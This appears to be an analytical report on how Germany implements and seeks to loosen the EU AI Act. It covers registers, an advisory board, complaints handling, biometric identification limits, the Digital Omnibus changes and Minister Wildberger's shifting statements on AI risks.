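AlgorithmWatch wants a public register of the AI systems that federal authorities use, listing each system's purpose, its effects on fundamental rights and the environment, and the people responsible for it. The planned EU database of high-risk systems will not provide this, because it will include only a small share of authorities' systems and give few details about each. The BMDS already runs a "marketplace of AI possibilities" where federal bodies can present their systems, but Sombetzki argues that voluntary entries will always leave gaps.

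Botta supports a public register and sees no conflict with EU law, since the AI Act mainly regulates product safety and not how a state informs its citizens. The Netherlands already has such a register. The Greens' motion would have turned the marketplace into a binding public register.

The non-public register that parliament added covers high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. Providers must register these systems before selling them. Federal bodies must register before using them, but the Länder's public bodies do not have to.

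The AI Act requires a national register for AI systems used in critical infrastructure, so the register was not a concession to AlgorithmWatch. Keeping it secret makes sense because it could help someone attack the power grid. But citizens will not be able to use it to find out whether a federal office uses AI to decide on an application.

### An advisory board

AlgorithmWatch, vzbv and Botta all called for an AI advisory board at the Bundesnetzagentur, and AlgorithmWatch and vzbv named the existing board for digital services as a model. Blinn drafted a clause that would give the board 16 members, eight from civil society and four each from research and business associations. The board would meet at least four times a year, normally in public, and could demand information from the supervisors. As a consumer federation, vzbv would have been an obvious candidate for a civil society seat.

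The bill only required the coordination centre to involve civil society, trade unions, business and researchers in an "appropriate, transparent and regular" way. Blinn objected that a single hearing a year would meet this requirement. The concern is reasonable, because companies will have regular contact with the agency anyway, such as in its test laboratory.

Instead of creating an advisory board, the Bundestag passed a resolution under which its digital committee will discuss the AI Act every six months with people from public administration, business, civil society and research. The SPD presented this as continuous involvement. According to the Bundestag's committee report, the Left voted against the resolution, and the Greens and the AfD abstained. The discussions may help parliament monitor the government, but they are a poor substitute for an advisory board, because participants advise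 members of parliament rather than the supervisors and gain no right to see the supervisors' documents. The arrangement is also not part of the KI-MIG, so a later committee could drop it without changing the law.

### Complaints and explanations

The critics had more success over the complaints system. The ministry's September draft had required an easily accessible and user-friendly system. The cabinet replaced these words with a reference to technical standards for people with disabilities, which do not ensure that the system is easy for everyone else to use. AlgorithmWatch and vzbv protested, and parliament restored the wording.

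In the explanation of its amendments, the committee also confirmed, as Blinn had asked, that supervisors enforce the right to an explanation of individual decisions based on high-risk AI. Someone who is refused a loan without a proper explanation, for example, can now take the matter to the supervisor. Blinn also asked for a duty to give consumers practical help with using their rights, but the law does not include one.

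Parliament also did not require the Bundesnetzagentur to remain the contact for a complaint after forwarding it to another authority, although the law on digital services requires this. Blinn fears that a complaint could begin on a modern website and continue by letter or fax. The explanation of the amendment says the system should stay user-friendly when the agency forwards a complaint, but it cannot make a Land authority use the agency's portal. The Greens' motion, which called for binding deadlines, failed.

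The KI-MIG's section on complaints does not require the Bundesnetzagentur to publish the number of complaints it receives or their outcomes. The Greens had wanted regular published analyses to reveal patterns of violations. Parliament asked the agency to develop indicators for the quality of its advice services, but not for its handling of complaints.

### Face recognition and other remote identification

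AlgorithmWatch also asked parliament to ban remote biometric identification in public spaces, which recognises people from a distance, for example by their faces. The AI Act already prohibits the police from doing this in real time, with exceptions, and sets conditions for searching recordings afterwards, but member states may adopt stricter rules. Sombetzki wrote in March 2026 that German law gave law enforcement no legal basis for either practice, but that authorities repeatedly stretched existing powers to justify it.

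She also accused the interior and justice ministries of planning laws that partly contradicted the AI Act. Their drafts would allow law enforcement authorities to automatically compare biometric data with publicly available material online.

The drafts may conflict with the Act's ban on indiscriminately built face recognition databases, depending on how the search would work. Quickly comparing one face with millions of online pictures normally requires a searchable collection of faces. The ministries would need a method that avoids such a collection or limits it to targeted searches. The BMDS did not write these drafts, so the criticism applies more to the government as a whole than to Wildberger's ministry.

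The Greens' motion would have banned real-time and later identification in public spaces, and any national project to build the forbidden databases. Because the motion was rejected, the KI-MIG added nothing to the AI Act's limits. The ban would have offered limited protection anyway, because the Bundestag could have lifted it with the same simple majority it needs to give law enforcement new powers.

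## The ministry's support for looser AI rules

The German government was asking the EU to relax some of the AI Act's limits while the Bundestag was deciding how Germany would enforce them. Civil society groups and some Bundesrat committees feared that looser limits would weaken people's rights, but Bavaria and several industry associations wanted bigger changes.

### What Germany asked for in Brussels

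In October 2025 Germany sent Brussels more than ten pages of proposed changes to the EU's digital laws, because the European Commission was about to present a package of amendments. *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025) attributed a draft to the BMDS, while *Digital omnibus* (Table.Media, 2025) attributed the paper to the government as a whole. The government had negotiated internally for weeks, according to *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* (heise online). The BMDS probably led the work, but the other ministries share responsibility for the result. The request to postpone the duties for high-risk AI was clearly Wildberger's own, since he had proposed it months earlier.

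The government wanted these duties to start a year later. It also wanted to delete the fundamental rights impact assessment, extend the Act's research exemption to real-world tests, and give all small and medium-sized companies a concession that the Act reserved for the very smallest.

heise online warned that the last change would free 99 percent of EU companies from many of the Act's duties. This is exaggerated, because the concession only lets companies set up their quality management in a simplified way. The outlet's warning that a wider research exemption could hollow out the Act is more serious. At present the exemption does not cover real-world tests. Without that limit, and depending on the wording, a company might have tried out unfinished recruitment software on real applicants before the Act's duties applied.

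On 21 April 2026, the German government described its position in more detail in a reply to the Bundesrat signed by Thomas Jarzombek, a parliamentary state secretary at the BMDS. It had pushed for removing some uses from the Act's high-risk list and for checking AI in products under the procedures that already apply to those products. It also wanted the EU to clarify that simple statistical models, such as linear or logistic regression, fall outside the Act.

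The government said these changes should not lower the Act's level of protection. That aim is hard to reconcile with its request on statistical models. Banks have long used logistic regression for credit scoring, so customers refused credit because of such a model could lose the Act's protection, although data protection law would still apply.

### What the rights assessment adds

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify the market surveillance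 authority of the results.

The government told the Bundesrat that the data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, was now sufficient. It gave no reason, but noted that the European Parliament took essentially the same position.

The two assessments overlap. The GDPR requires a data protection assessment when processing personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, including a risk of discrimination. Under the AI Act, an authority that has already done this assessment only has to add what is missing.

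However, the data protection assessment centres on the people whose data an organisation processes. If an authority wrongly refuses a parent's application for benefits, the children suffer too, even if the system holds no data about them. An organisation also normally keeps its data protection assessment to itself and must consult the regulator only if a high risk remains. Without Article 27, AI supervisors would lose an early source of information about how public bodies use high-risk systems.

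The government's claim is therefore only partly right. The overlap between the two assessments also weakens the case for deleting Article 27, because it reduces the extra work the article causes.

The Digital Omnibus on AI probably kept the Article 27 duty in some form. The regulation's first 41 recitals explain changes to many of the Act's articles but do not mention Article 27, although recitals do not always cover every change. If the duty survived, it will apply from December 2027 with the other rules for high-risk uses.

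### The split over Bavaria's motion

The resolution the government answered in April began as a motion from Bavaria, whose governing party, the CSU, is also in the federal coalition. Bavaria called the AI Act a brake on AI and demanded an immediate moratorium on AI regulation and its application.

In December 2025, the Bundesrat's committees for EU affairs and the economy recommended adopting the motion unchanged, but those for labour, digital affairs and the interior opposed the moratorium. According to the Bundesrat paper with their recommendations, these three committees expected the moratorium to delay useful work on simpler implementation and to increase uncertainty for companies.

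The labour committee went further, writing that Bavaria had not shown how the Act held back the economy and that protecting fundamental rights could not be weighed against faster growth. It defended the rights assessment as central to preventing discrimination and cited systems that employers use for hiring and promotion. This was not the best example, because Article 27 does not normally apply to private employers. The digital committee considered the Act a burden on innovation, especially for small companies, but denied that it threatened the economy as a whole.

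On 19 December, the Bundesrat plenary largely followed the labour committee. It dropped the moratorium and the demand to reduce the duty to conduct rights assessments, saying only that these assessments could require considerable effort in individual cases. It still wanted a narrower high-risk category and asked for lighter rules or a full or partial exemption for security authorities. The federal government thus went further than the Länder on rights assessments, even though the Länder's own authorities would have to carry them out.

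### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On timing, Germany got what it had asked for and in one case more.

| Subject | German request | Digital Omnibus on AI |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | Duties start one year later | From 2 December 2027, 16 months later |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties start one year later | From 2 August 2028, 12 months later |
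| Simplified quality management | For all small and medium-sized companies | For all small and medium-sized companies |
| Existing product testing bodies | May also assess AI | May do so for 18 months from 27 July 2026, under conditions |

The Commission and other governments also wanted to simplify the Act, so this does not prove that Germany caused the changes.

The EU justified the new dates in the recitals of its *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026) by citing late technical standards and the late creation of national authorities. Germany was one of the states that had missed the deadline for the authorities, so its own delay helped justify the postponement it wanted. Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents testing companies, had already complained to Euronews (2025) that the system could not fully function until states had named their authorities. There is no sign that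 Germany delayed its law to secure the postponement, and in March 2026 Wildberger was still urging the Bundestag to hurry.

The postponement's effects after 2027 are a stronger objection than the 16-month delay itself. A provider that lawfully sells a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company that sells recruitment software in 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years without significantly changing its design. The Act sets a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

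The main change for industrial AI is that machinery moves to its own EU regulation, an approach the Act already used for some other sectors. The EU also narrowed the term "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. Software that only improves a machine's performance or makes it easier to use no longer counts as a safety component. For products that remain under the Act, such as medical devices, the Commission can limit individual requirements if product law offers equal protection.

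These changes largely match the German demand to avoid double regulation of manufacturers. How much they reduce protection will depend on the requirements the Commission writes into the machinery rules.

The Omnibus also tightened the Act in one respect, by banning AI systems for making depictions of child sexual abuse or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems whose providers fail to take reasonable precautions against such foreseeable results. But companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI; they only have to take measures that promote this.

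### Too much easing or too little

In November 2025, three NGOs wrote to EU Commissioner Henna Virkkunen that the planned changes went far beyond simplification and would deregulate core elements of the AI Act and data protection law (Euronews, 2025). They were criticising the Commission, but their criticism also applies to the German government, which wanted to go further by deleting the rights assessment.

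Industry associations welcomed the direction of the changes but wanted them to go further. The KI Bundesverband (2025) found many of its demands in the Commission's proposal and praised the plan to start the high-risk duties only once technical standards were published. The EU then chose fixed dates instead. *Position Paper on the Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus*, an industry submission in the Bundestag's lobby register, had asked for at least 24 months because key standards were unlikely to be ready before December 2026. Even if they are ready then, companies will have only about a year to apply them to high-risk uses such as recruitment.

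The same submission proposed moving the requirements for all regulated products into the laws for each sector. The EU did this only for machinery. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the Federation of German Industries (BDI), called for closer alignment with sector laws and for making industrial AI the main objective of European policy.

The chambers of commerce (DIHK) called the wider package of digital amendments a step in the right direction but said it failed to make the law less complex. The digital economy association BVDW also supported many of the changes to the AI Act but said the draft created new legal uncertainty on several central points. A longer postponement would not resolve these objections, because both are about clarity.

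In October 2025, the government asked for only modest relief from data protection rules and promised not to lower the level of protection. A year later, Leisegang (2026) wrote in *Im Takt der Wirtschaft* that the government wanted to weaken the GDPR so that AI companies could train their models on personal data. If so, it wants to loosen the law that it expects to make the separate rights assessment unnecessary.

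### The Digital Summit and the "AI nation"

At the federal government's Digital Summit in Berlin in early November 2026, Wildberger presented a paper on Germany as an "AI nation" by 2030. A task force of ministries had agreed on the paper's goals and measures and gave the country 12 to 18 months to decide on its direction.

Journalists criticised the summit's choice of guests. Menhard (2026) wrote in *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission* that the organisers had either not invited civil society groups or moved them to side events. Leisegang also found civil society largely absent and inferred that the government did not want it there. Neither gave numbers, and both wrote as critics of the summit. But their accounts are consistent, and Kai Dittmann of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights group, complained that privacy and access to public authorities had received too little attention.

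In a keynote, Wildberger divided the German debate into "Team Ja" and "Team Nein" and invited everyone to join Team Ja. According to Menhard, his Team Nein included people who point to the risks of AI or doubt that it does what its makers promise. This describes the critics poorly. AlgorithmWatch, for instance, wants a public register of the AI that authorities use, a demand that assumes authorities will use AI.

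Menhard also mentions research by LobbyControl, a group that monitors lobbying, into Wildberger's personal connections with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and suggests that these connections explain why the summit ignored critical questions. That goes too far, because a government that hopes AI will revive a weak economy has reason to put growth first even without them.

The criticism of the paper itself is better supported. In *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026), the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital rights centre, objected that many measures were old plans under a new label and that new ones lacked money or legal substance. It said that society, officially the paper's framework, hardly appeared among the measures, which focused on industrial policy. The centre was most puzzled that the ministries barely discussed EU laws such as the AI Act, or left them out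 altogether. The omission is odd, given that the BMDS had spent a year trying to change the Act and had just set up its enforcement.

Wildberger's case for light rules is mainly economic. In an interview with the news agency dpa on 1 December, published by Ostfriesen-Zeitung as *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI*, he called growth of more than four or five percent "totally realistic" if Germany adopted AI much faster. He said slow adoption was a problem in all areas, not just for the state. He wanted the country to become more open to technology again and to use the proceeds of growth to help people through the changes. Germany has not sustained growth at that rate for decades, and he gave no estimate of how much the AI Act reduces growth.

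### Wildberger's warnings about AI

Two months before the summit, Wildberger had sounded more like his critics. According to *Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht* (2026), a report on the financial news site FinanzNachrichten.de, he called for international oversight modelled on nuclear supervision after incidents with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. He said "the risks are real". Later in September he demanded more safety from AI companies, according to the same site's *Wildberger fordert mehr Sicherheit von KI-Unternehmen* (2026).

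The Bundestag also debated AI regulation that month at the Greens' request, and speakers from several parties thanked them for it, according to Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). Jarzombek warned in September against expecting simple solutions.

These positions can be consistent. Germany mostly sought looser rules for particular uses of AI, such as credit scoring, and for AI in products. The September warnings were about powerful systems acting on their own. A minister can reasonably want less paperwork for a machine builder and stricter control of the companies that develop the most capable models. In the October 2025 paper, the government also wanted criteria other than computing power to help decide which of those models pose a systemic risk. But such criteria could bring small, capable models under the strict rules as easily as they could release large ones.

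The wider research exemption is harder to defend after the incidents. Germany had asked the EU to exempt real-world tests from the AI Act, but autonomous agents can do damage during such tests as well as after their release. A global authority would need the agreement of the United States and China and would probably take years to create, while the Act already gives the Commission powers over the developers of general-purpose models. One would expect someone who thinks the risks are urgent to say how Europe should use those powers, and the "AI nation" paper was an obvious place to do so.

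The division into two teams also does not fit the September statements, since by Menhard's description Wildberger himself would have belonged to Team Nein. In the December interview he again warned of faster and more far-reaching cyberattacks through AI, but stressed that citizens and companies are responsible for securing their own systems. Claudia Plattner, president of the Federal Office for Information Security, had been firmer with developers in October, calling the AI industry's voluntary commitments insufficient, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor* (2026).

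The government plans to expand a German AI safety institute, and all ministries endorsed this in the "AI nation" paper. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie fears that the institute could be little more than a name and a few jobs grouped together on paper at Plattner's agency.
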